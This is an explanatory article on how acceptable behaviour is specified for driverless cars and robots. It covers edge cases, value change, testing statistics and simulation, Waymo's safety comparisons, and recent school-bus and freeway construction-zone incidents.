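# Edge cases and changing human values as weak points for autonomous vehicles and robots

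## What it means to specify acceptable behaviour for a machine that moves

Driverless cars, delivery robots and household robots are embodied AI, which means AI systems that act in the physical world through a body. Nobody sits at the controls to judge each situation, so the makers have to decide beforehand, at least roughly, which behaviour is acceptable. The machine's specification is whatever defines that behaviour: rules, numerical objectives, training data, limits on use, or a mixture. A specification can fail because something happens that nobody planned for, or because people change their minds about what they want from the machine. Researchers have studied both failures much more closely in vehicles than in robots.

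A driverless car on a two-lane street with a solid centre line comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane. The van's driver has gone into a building, and a cyclist is approaching in the oncoming lane, which the car would have to enter to pass. The car could wait for the van to move, which might take one minute or twenty. It could squeeze past immediately with its wheels just over the line, or let the cyclist go by and then pass with more room. Human drivers make this choice without much thought, and they don't all choose the same way. Somebody had to specify the car's response in advance, and there are five places where they could have done so.

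### Five places to put the answer

In Britain, the relevant written rule is Rule 129 of The Highway Code (*General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*). It forbids crossing a solid white line on the driver's own side but makes an exception for passing a stationary vehicle, "provided the road is clear". So the car should let the cyclist through and then go, but an engineer still has to turn "clear" into a number of metres or seconds. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) points out that traffic rules are deliberately vague, and that translating them straight into formulas hides assumptions that others cannot easily trace later.

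Some road lines have no such exception, and an engineer can enter "never cross" as a hard constraint, a limit the software may not breach for any reason. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a scene almost identical to this one, with an obstacle blocking the lane. Under hard constraints on both edges of the lane, the car braked to a stop and stayed there, adding to the obstruction for the traffic behind it.

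The same simulation came out differently once Gerdes and Thornton treated the line as a cost. A car's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together drive it without a human driver, contains a motion planner, which scores possible paths and picks the cheapest. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, use a planner with this cost function:

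*J* = *w*₁ × (path length) + *w*₂ × (smoothness) + *w*₃ × (obstacle clearance) + *w*₄ × (traffic rules)

Each term is a penalty, and each *w* is a weight that a person chose. If *w*₄ is very large, the car stays behind the van. If it is modest, the car goes round, and the weight on clearance affects how much room it leaves. New Atlas described tests at Stanford in which the car could either pass close to the obstacle, which keeps the law-breaking small but frightens the passenger on that side, or pass well clear of it in the opposite lane.

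Weights combine to produce policies that nobody wrote down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crossing the line carries a penalty of 30 points and standing still carries a penalty of one point a second. A planner given the length of the van's stop would wait if it was shorter than half a minute and otherwise pull out, though no engineer decided that half a minute was the right limit. A planner that adds up penalties over only the next ten seconds would never pull out, because waiting could add no more than ten points.

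A system can also learn its answer from examples. Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* contrasts explicit programming with the implicit route, in which a neural network learns from data. If the recordings come from city drivers who routinely pull round double-parked vans, the network will tend to do the same and leave oncoming cyclists about as much room as those drivers did, though no line of code contains that decision. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, add that it can be hard to say why a trained model chose a particular action, which makes this the hardest of the five places to inspect.

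The car's makers also choose where and when it drives. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they designed it to work. A company could leave out streets with heavy delivery traffic, or run the service only when few vans are about. The car would then meet stopped vans less often, but vans stop on other streets and at other hours too, so the makers would still have to decide what the car should do when it meets one.

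Finally, a vehicle or robot that is unsure what to do can put a question to human staff at a distance, which is called remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote staff do not watch the cars continuously. They respond to requests from the driving system, which can use or reject their advice. Waymo had about 70 such people on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. In the scene with the van, the car would stop, send its request, and perhaps receive the suggestion to go round once the cyclist has passed. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo's ordinary agents could not drive it round themselves, because only a special response team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla, by contrast, told the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for its report *Remote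 Back Seat Operators*, that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. None of the seven companies the senator's office questioned would disclose how often its staff step in, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a driverless car's acceptable behaviour comes from people answering questions.

A working vehicle usually draws on several of these at once, and they can conflict. One way to handle conflicts is to rank the rules so that the planner gives up the less important one first. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), for example, ranks staying inside a solid line above staying inside a dashed one. Robots have the same five places available, but a household robot has nothing like the Highway Code to start from, so it relies more on costs, examples and remote operators.

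### Values, norms and laws

So far "acceptable" has done a lot of work without a definition. It covers at least three different things.

A value is a belief about what is good or desirable, such as safety, privacy or fairness. Designers often use Friedman and Hendry's working definition, quoted by Gabriel and Ghazavi, of values as "what is important to people in their lives ...". Values alone are too general to determine how a vehicle should behave. Everyone on a street may value safety, for example, and still not know how long a car should wait behind a van. A norm is more specific because it is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what to do in a given kind of situation. A law is a norm that a public authority has enacted and can enforce.

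The specification is separate from all of these. It is what the machine runs on, together with the limits and the staff around it, and it may reflect people's values and norms well or badly. Salem and colleagues define a behaviour specification more narrowly, as a consistent set of requirements for the manoeuvres a vehicle may perform under stated conditions. Their definition suits documents that engineers write, but it leaves out whatever a network learned from its training data, so the wider sense is more useful here.

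Traffic law often differs from the norms drivers follow. A car that keeps exactly to the speed limit in the left lane of an American highway obeys the law but annoys everyone stuck behind it. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that those drivers will be any less annoyed because the car is driving itself. They also observe that city drivers cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle, even though the law, read literally, requires them to wait.

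A specification has to settle which of the two to follow when they disagree. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists and showed them a video close to the scene with the van. An automated car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, on a road with solid double yellow lines and an empty opposite lane. Its passenger must not be late for a meeting. When sorting the answers, the researchers separated "regulatory compliance" (keeping to the formal rules) from "social legitimacy" (acting in ways that other road users find fair, courteous and appropriate). The specialists put safety first and were willing to bend the traffic rule where the context justified it.

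Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* takes the stricter position that automated vehicles should follow the law, and that the only good reason to break it is to avoid a collision. On that view, a car behind a parked van should not cross a line the law forbids it to cross, because it can avoid a collision by standing still. The interviews do not refute this. Twelve of the 18 specialists were academics and six worked in industry, so the study shows how people who build and study these cars reason about them, but offers little evidence of what a cyclist or a resident would tolerate. A company has to take a position on this disagreement before it puts the car on the road.

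### Two ways for a specification to go wrong

An edge case is a rare situation at or beyond the limits of what the designers planned for. There are several types, all of which the designers failed to foresee when they wrote the specification. Suppose the van's handbrake slips and the empty van starts rolling backwards towards the waiting car. The engineers wrote "keep your distance and wait" for vehicles that either stand still or drive off. Everyone agrees that the car should get out of the way, so the problem is a gap in foresight rather than a disagreement about values. Some such gaps will always remain because, as Salem and colleagues say, developers can never fully define at design time the conditions in which the system will have to operate.

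Value change is a change over time in which values matter, how much they matter, what they mean or what they require. It can make a specification wrong for situations that the designers foresaw perfectly well. The Highway Code's *Updates* for September 2023 include a clean example. The default speed limit in built-up areas of Wales had been 30 miles per hour, and it became 20. A car that did 30 along a street in Cardiff with street lights and no special signs was within the law that August and over the limit in October. The street had not changed, and neither had the car. (The amendment dates the change in the law. How many people in Wales had come to care more about slow traffic, and when, is a separate question.)

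This is also among the easiest kinds of value change to handle, because the new requirement was written down, numerical and public. An unwritten norm, such as how much room a car should leave a cyclist, can shift over several years without anyone announcing it.

The two problems can occur together. Suppose the van has narrowed the pavement as well, and a delivery robot meets a wheelchair user there with no room for both to pass. If the designers never planned for this, it is an edge case. But there may also be no settled norm about who gives way, because pavement robots are new. An engineer might patch the software so that the robot stops and lets the person find a way round it. People might tolerate that while robots are a novelty but find it outrageous once there are dozens on every street, and the patch would then be out of date.

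The two problems need different remedies. Collecting more data and testing more widely should help with the rolling van, or at least with similar cases. Neither helps with the Welsh speed limit if the tests still count 30 as the right answer. The car would pass every test, and its makers would grow more confident in behaviour that had become unacceptable. Recorded driving has the same weakness, because a network trained on Welsh roads before the change learned from people who were driving to the old limit. Salem and colleagues accordingly list, among the requirements for a behaviour specification, that developers must be able to adapt it when the needs of the people it serves change, though this is hard to do for most of the five places.

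### What a body adds

Plenty of software has unforeseen inputs and users who change their minds. One difference with a car or a robot is that the harm can be physical and permanent. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can usually ignore it, but a cyclist can't ignore being hit by a car. A software update may prevent the next collision, but it doesn't help the person already hurt.

A moving car also has very little time to ask remote staff for help. Waymo gives the median one-way delay between car and staff as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, so it covers nearly seven metres while a question and its answer are transmitted, and more while the person looks at the picture and thinks. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds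 can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established the equivalent figure for remote advice. Asking therefore suits a car that has already stopped behind the van much better than one that meets a hazard at speed.

Several companies told the senator's office that if a car cannot reach its staff in time, it will typically pull over to the side of the road, a state the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". This is a sensible default, but it assumes the car can reach the roadside unaided. A stationary car can also cause problems, as the blocked lane in the Stanford simulation showed.

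Many of the people at risk never agreed to take part. The passenger chose the ride and can choose another taxi tomorrow, but a cyclist's interests affect the car's behaviour only if somebody builds them in. Suryana and colleagues try to do this explicitly by giving the cyclist a score between 0 and 1 that falls when the car comes too close or follows too closely for too long. If that score, or a similar one for the driver or the policymaker, drops below a threshold, the system plans a new path. The researchers drew on studies of how cyclists experience passing traffic, which is better than guessing, but the designers still decide how close is too close. If they get it wrong, the error is repeated in every vehicle that runs the same software, whereas a careless human driver controls only one.

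## Edge cases and why testing does not exhaust them

A company that installs the same software in thousands of cars has a strong reason to find errors early. The usual method is to drive a lot, fix whatever goes wrong, and drive some more. This works well for common problems but badly for edge cases, mostly for arithmetic reasons. The arithmetic depends on what counts as an edge case, which engineers disagree about.

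### What counts as an edge case

*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) surveyed methods for finding edge cases and found no definition shared across the field. It adopted Vater and co-authors' definition of an edge case as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention before a vehicle can handle it reasonably and safely. Rare situations include those that a single car might never meet but that a full-scale fleet meets often enough to cause trouble. Novel situations count even if they soon become common, as electric scooters did after they first appeared in cities.

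Vater and co-authors distinguish edge cases from corner cases by the number of conditions involved. In an edge case, one condition is extreme, such as exceptionally poor visibility. In a corner case, several ordinary conditions coincide, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and a car ahead that brakes suddenly. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, uses "corner case" differently in the essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, to mean that two or more values are at an edge simultaneously. Thick fog over black ice would fit that definition, but the rainy bend would not, because none of its conditions is extreme.

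The difference matters for testing. An engineer who lists 20 conditions and tests each at its extreme has 20 tests to run. Testing every combination would take more than a million, even if each condition can only be present or absent. Koopman gives an example in which nothing is extreme, involving a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which appear in any decent training set. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. Most of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably, so "edge case" can stand for both where the difference doesn't matter.

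Some researchers also use "anomaly" to mean an edge case, which Rahmani and colleagues think is a mistake. An anomaly is data that differs greatly from the system's expected input. A strange object far from the road is an anomaly but does not affect the car. High speed, poor visibility and a sharp turn may each look normal in the data and still be dangerous together.

ISO 21448 is the international standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise although no component has failed. For example, a working camera may be unable to make out a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios by looking for triggering conditions, the features of a scene that set off dangerous behaviour, such as the low sun.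 An unknown hazardous scenario need not be rare, since it could happen daily on a street where nobody has tested. Rahmani and colleagues point out that the standard contains no numerical definition of an edge case, so it gives companies no threshold for how rare an event must be before it needs no special attention.

Koopman now prefers to define an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common in the world. High-visibility vests, for example, are an edge case for a system whose trainers avoided construction zones. He adds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle shows that it has met an edge case. This definition is useful for engineers because it stops a company from excusing a bad failure as a freak event. But it is too broad to distinguish gaps in foresight from changes in values. The car still doing 30 in Cardiff would also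 count as under-trained, although only the speed limit had changed.

### How many miles would be enough

A company could drive its cars until it had enough evidence that they were safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how long that would take. Its benchmark was the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. Then *R* = 1 − *F* is the chance of getting through that mile without one, and *R*ⁿ is the chance of getting through *n* miles. If a fleet covers *n* miles without a death, the confidence *C* that its true rate is no worse than *F* is

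*C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ

and solving for the distance gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3.0. With *F* at 1.09 in 100 million, ln(*R*) is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 275 million miles. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone, so doing so is fair evidence that the cars are no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

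This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. By Kalra and Paddock's formula for records that include failures, a single death raises the distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it lies below a limit, would require observing (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety before a company puts its cars on sale.

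Ten years later, by June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so it should have passed the smaller of these distances, 275 million miles, early in July. Reaching that distance doesn't complete the proof, because *R* is a constant in the formula, while Waymo's total mixes many releases of its software and hardware. Waymo also says that it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths with statistical confidence. Mileage is also a poor way to approve the next version of the software, because the evidence is available only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

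### Why fixing each failure may barely help

Driving more miles can also make a car safer if engineers fix every hazard the fleet meets. How well this works depends on how the risk is spread among hazards. Imagine two fleets. One faces ten hazards and meets each once per 100,000 miles. The other faces 10,000 hazards and meets each once per 100 million miles. Both fleets meet some hazard once every 10,000 miles on average, and nobody could tell which was which from their first few weeks on the road.

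Now both fleets drive 10 million miles, and their engineers fix each hazard perfectly the first time it appears. A hazard that occurs λ times per mile stays hidden for *M* miles with probability e^(−λ*M*), so the expected risk left after *M* miles is the sum of λe^(−λ*M*) over all the hazards.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 10 | 10,000 |
| Miles between meetings with a given hazard | 100,000 | 100 million |
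| Miles between hazards of any kind, at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected meetings with a given hazard in 10 million miles, if unfixed | 100 | 0.1 |
| Share of the risk left after fixing | almost none | about 90% |
| Miles between hazards of any kind, afterwards | effectively unlimited | about 11,000 |

The engineers with the long list will have fixed about 950 faults by then. The programme would look successful to them, but it would have cut the risk by less than a tenth. They would need about 230 million miles to remove nine-tenths of the risk.

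In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) supposes that a vehicle meets one unsafe surprise every million miles, drawn from 100,000 kinds that each occur once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal 1% of these kinds, and fixing them would lengthen the average gap between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy tail, meaning that many kinds of event are each extremely rare but together make up much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never reach acceptable safety. Vehicles would also need a way to detect surprises so that they can stay safe despite the uncertainty.

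We don't yet know how heavy the tail is, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The example also optimistically assumes that every fix works. In his later essay, Koopman doubts this for systems that learn the whole driving task from data, because it can be hard to work out which extra examples would correct a faulty behavior. Some retraining for school buses has already had disappointing results. The list of hazards also grows as new things appear on the streets.

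Large fleets encounter rare events routinely. A service that gives half a million rides a week should expect a one-in-a-million-rides event every two weeks. The long-list fleet, driving 4 million miles a week, would meet about 400 hazards a week at the start. But larger fleets also learn faster. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would cover the 230 million miles in a little over a year. Scale hardly helps in Koopman's more pessimistic version, because a surprise that occurs once per 100 billion miles would take about 480 years to appear. A large fleet can therefore learn to handle a moderately heavy tail, with some harm to the people it encounters in the meantime, but it makes almost no progress against a very heavy one.

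All these calculations treat hazards as independent, but sometimes they aren't. Koopman warns that a power cut or an earthquake could put many cars in the same unfamiliar situation at once. If one in ten of Waymo's 3,000 cars requested help at the same time, the 70 or so remote staff on duty would receive 300 requests. Cars may also fail to request help when they need it, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were never trained on.

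### Looking for rare scenes instead of waiting for them

Developers can look for rare scenes in the recordings they already have. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this. Software first labels the recordings with objects, road features and predicted movements. Rules then pick out stretches that fit one of 11 categories, including trouble with cyclists, debris on the road and vehicles cutting in. A language model that can interpret images also searches for unusual objects. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, these steps selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that selection, or 0.03% of the original miles.

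That is still one mile in about 3,300. A hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles is far rarer, and had only about a 6% chance of appearing anywhere in those recordings. The rules also depend on labels that software produced, so they could miss an unusual object that the software labeled as something ordinary.

Engineers can also write down dangerous scenarios that the fleet has never encountered. Rahmani and colleagues call such methods knowledge-driven, because experts work from past accidents, theory and experience of the field. Testers can then vary the speeds, distances and light in each scenario. Crash reports are a good source of these scenarios. Waymo says it reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and tested its software in simulations of them. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it,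 and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes people make, but they can't show whether it makes mistakes that people don't, such as the one on Koopman's slides, where a vision system failed to detect a person because they were next to a light pole.

Once developers have a collection of rare scenes, they need a way to mark a car's answers. Waymo released 4,021 of its mined segments, about 12 hours of driving, for outside researchers to test their models on. The method of marking is worth following in some detail, because it shows how much human judgement goes into a test of this kind. For each scene, human raters find the moment when the car has to make a decision. They look at a small set of paths that a model has proposed, choose three, and mark each out of ten. They take off two points for a fault in safety,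 legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A researcher's model then proposes its own path for the next five seconds. It receives

score = *s* × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0)

where *s* is the raters' mark for one of the three paths and *d* is the model's distance from that path, in multiples of an allowed margin. At three seconds and full speed, the margin is one metre to the side and four metres lengthwise. A model inside the margin keeps the whole mark, and one at twice the margin keeps a tenth of it. The best of the three results counts, and nothing scores below 4.

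The gains so far are modest. On an internal test set, Xu and colleagues' baseline model scored 7.14. Training on the rare scenes raised that to 7.22, and adding more cameras and letting the model try several answers raised it to 7.39. On the public test set, the best of the entries they describe, Poutine, scored 7.986. An average on this scale can hide many poor choices, because a model that chose perfectly in two scenes out of three and got the minimum score in the third would average 8. Poutine's developers also used the score as the training reward, so some of its lead may come from learning what the raters like.

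The raters' marks also specify, to a small extent, what behaviour is acceptable. A legal fault lowers the mark as much as a safety fault, and timid braking lowers it half as much. If people came to prefer more cautious cars, the marks would be out of date, even though the scenes would be just as rare.

This test's biggest limitation is that it is open-loop, meaning the model proposes a path but never drives it, so nothing in the scene reacts and small errors can't build up. Xu and colleagues accepted this limitation because simulating the sensors realistically would have taken too much computing.

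Simulators do let the car act, and testers don't have to wait for rare events. O'Kelly et al. (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a crash on a simulated highway. An ordinary simulation produces each traffic situation about as often as it happens in reality, so nearly all the runs are uneventful. Importance sampling produces dangerous situations more often and then corrects for their higher frequency. If a situation comes up 100 times as often as in real traffic, each crash that results from it counts as a hundredth of a crash. The technique was 2 to 20 times as fast as ordinary sampling. But it starts from a model of normal traffic, so it can't find a hazard that the model leaves out.

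Newer simulators generate the scenes themselves. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a "World Model" built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that produces interactive 3D environments. A simulation can follow a real event at first and then continue with generated camera images and lidar (laser measurements of distance). Waymo's examples include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. The Decoder also lists flooded residential streets and snow on roads lined with palm trees, neither of which the fleet had ever encountered. According to The Decoder, most simulators in the industry are trained only on a company's own driving data, while Genie 3 was trained on a huge and varied collection of video. Waymo then trained it further to use what it had learned from flat video to generate lidar data for the company's own sensors.

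Generating scenes goes well beyond mining fleet data, because the fleet need never have encountered the scene. But a generated scene has to get the details that affect the sensors right, and there is very little real lidar data from tornadoes to compare it with. Rahmani and colleagues list the gap between simulation and reality among the field's main challenges. Someone also has to think of including an elephant in the first place. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation tests only what its users have thought of, and a generator with broad knowledge of the world reduces that limitation but doesn't remove it. Even a perfect simulator could show only what the car does near an elephant, and people would still have to decide what it should do.

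### Strange failures and fewer injuries

A defender of driverless cars could accept all of this and still think the comparison with human drivers matters more. People also meet unfamiliar situations on the road, and some drivers are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A fleet might behave bizarrely in rare scenes and still injure fewer people than human drivers would, and an injury in an ordinary crash matters just as much as one in a strange crash.

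The heavy tail of rare hazards only partly weakens this reply. It makes hazards hard to find and fix one at a time, but every crash counts toward the total, even if its cause never recurs. Hundreds of millions of miles of driving are therefore good evidence about the combined risk of hazards too rare to study individually. They are weaker evidence about a disaster that affects many cars at once, or about places and weather in which the fleet hasn't driven.

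The largest comparison comes from Waymo, which reports that up to June 2026 its driverless cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer such crashes, or about three instead of about 58. Crashes causing any injury were 82% fewer, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% fewer, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% fewer. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

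Waymo's human baseline uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and excludes freeways. Its researchers give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary across a city. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of these are not reported to police. They don't make this correction for serious injuries, so any under-reporting of those would make human drivers look safer than they are.

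The most recent outside check of Waymo's account of its own safety broadly supports it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American motor insurers, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which compares about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a reasonable person to have told the police, which left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Per mile, the cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

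The result for all police-reportable crashes varied much more between cities. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure is for injury crashes and also covers later years, so it doesn't contradict the 35%. The size of the reduction depends heavily on which crashes researchers count. The Institute's method also relies on judgements about what a reasonable person would report, and on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for them, and for now the claim that robotaxis are safer than people applies only to Waymo.

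Both studies compare the cars with all human drivers, including the drunk and the exhausted. That is the right comparison for judging whether the cars reduce harm today. Sober and attentive drivers would set a higher standard, but Waymo says that nobody has good data on how many miles they drive. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, and its cities get hardly any snow. Deaths are too few to analyse separately, because even human drivers would have had about three over the distance Waymo has driven, at the 2013 national rate.

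The exclusion of crashes without contact is the most relevant to edge cases. Police records don't include vehicles that nothing touched, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which its own car touched nothing, to keep the comparison fair. Suppose a robotaxi stops suddenly in an odd place, and two other cars collide as they swerve around it. If neither touches the robotaxi, the crash doesn't count against it.

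Crash counts leave out dangerous manoeuvres that end without a crash. A CNN analysis from June 2026, mentioned in a CNN report carried by Scripps News, found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or came within inches of pedestrians. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of its rides are uneventful. That may well be true, but without a count of how often human drivers do the same things, nobody can say whether the cars are better or worse in this respect.

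As a fleet grows, it can also become safer per mile while causing more problems for a city. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars. It also reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from freeways starting 11 November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard", after three drove into an active construction zone near Burlingame. Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions, which also means that crash comparisons don't include incidents of this kind.

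## Known rules in unforeseen scenes: robotaxis and delivery robots since 2025

The construction zone near Burlingame was an ordinary road hazard, unlike a tornado or an elephant. Waymo's engineers knew, as learner drivers do, that a car should stay out of a closed lane. In most of the incidents that American regulators have investigated since 2025, the designers likewise knew the rule, but the car broke it because the scene differed from what they had pictured.

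Two federal agencies supply the best evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes recall reports, but manufacturers write them, so the causes they list are the manufacturers' own findings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates independently and makes nonbinding recommendations. Its investigation of robotaxis and school buses is expected to take a year or more, and the account it published in March 2026 is preliminary.

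### School buses

In every American state, drivers going in either direction on a two-lane road without a median must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on a hinged arm, and drivers must stay stopped until the signals end.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which drew on a media report, the car first stopped, but then steered right to avoid the bus's front corner, turned left in front of the bus and drove past its entire left side. On the way, it passed close to children getting off the bus, and then passed the extended stop arm.

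NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the cause Waymo found when it looked into a rise in such incidents that October. It was unrelated to the angle, which was unusual because drivers mostly meet a school bus from in front or behind. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to let it through.

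The car had detected the bus and stopped for it, but a rule against obstructing buses then overrode the rule about protecting children. Both rules were sensible, and the faulty order between them did no known harm until engineers changed a different part of the software. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July, but those miles provided no evidence about how the faulty order would interact with the August release. That release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, about a week later.

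Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025, which doesn't fit well with Waymo's account. If any of those happened in May, the August software can't have caused it.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo sent out a correction so that its cars would no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. On 10 December, it filed a software recall (a formal safety recall whose remedy is a software update) covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

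The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 19 violations when the recall was announced and 23 by late January. In one, according to a district letter reported by Michigan Public (2025), the car drove past "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", with the student still in the road. On 19 December, a month after the fix, another Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child was about to cross to a waiting bus.

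The best-documented case, in Austin on 12 January 2026, involved a different kind of fault, a wrong answer from a remote human agent. According to the preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was heading east on a five-lane street in clear daylight when it approached a school bus facing west, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers went past the bus on the other side of the road, and the car then sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth human driver had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the extended arms, and the driver behind it did the same.

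The NTSB has not yet said why the agent gave the wrong answer. The November fix would probably not have helped, because it governed what a car does once the software has determined that a bus's signals are on. In this case, the car stopped correctly, then proceeded because of the agent's answer. Waymo's driving system can reject advice from staff, but it has little basis for rejecting the answer to its own query about whether the signals are on.

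On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The cars therefore kept passing buses, but the rate could still have fallen a long way. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, compared with almost a year since, and the fleet grew in the meantime. Some of the later incidents, like the one on 12 January, may also have had other causes.

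In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools were on holiday for part of that time, and police can only issue a citation if somebody notices the violation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses have cameras.

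Waymo also maintains that its cars handle school buses better than people do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer said that human drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. School transport directors estimate from surveys that there are 42 million such violations a year nationwide. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers.

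These totals don't show whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than human drivers, because there are far more human drivers than robotaxis. About two dozen Waymo violations in half a school year makes roughly 50 a year, or half of one per cent of 10,000. Waymo's cars therefore did worse than human drivers unless they made up at least one in 200 of the vehicles that meet a stopped school bus in Austin. Koopman roughly estimates that they did perhaps ten times worse, which on these numbers would correspond to a share of one in 2,000. Waymo says only that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

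### Freeway work zones

The first cluster of freeway incidents was in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones that the authorities had planned. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software didn't recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

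On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. That wording does not show how many of the seven cars had each problem.

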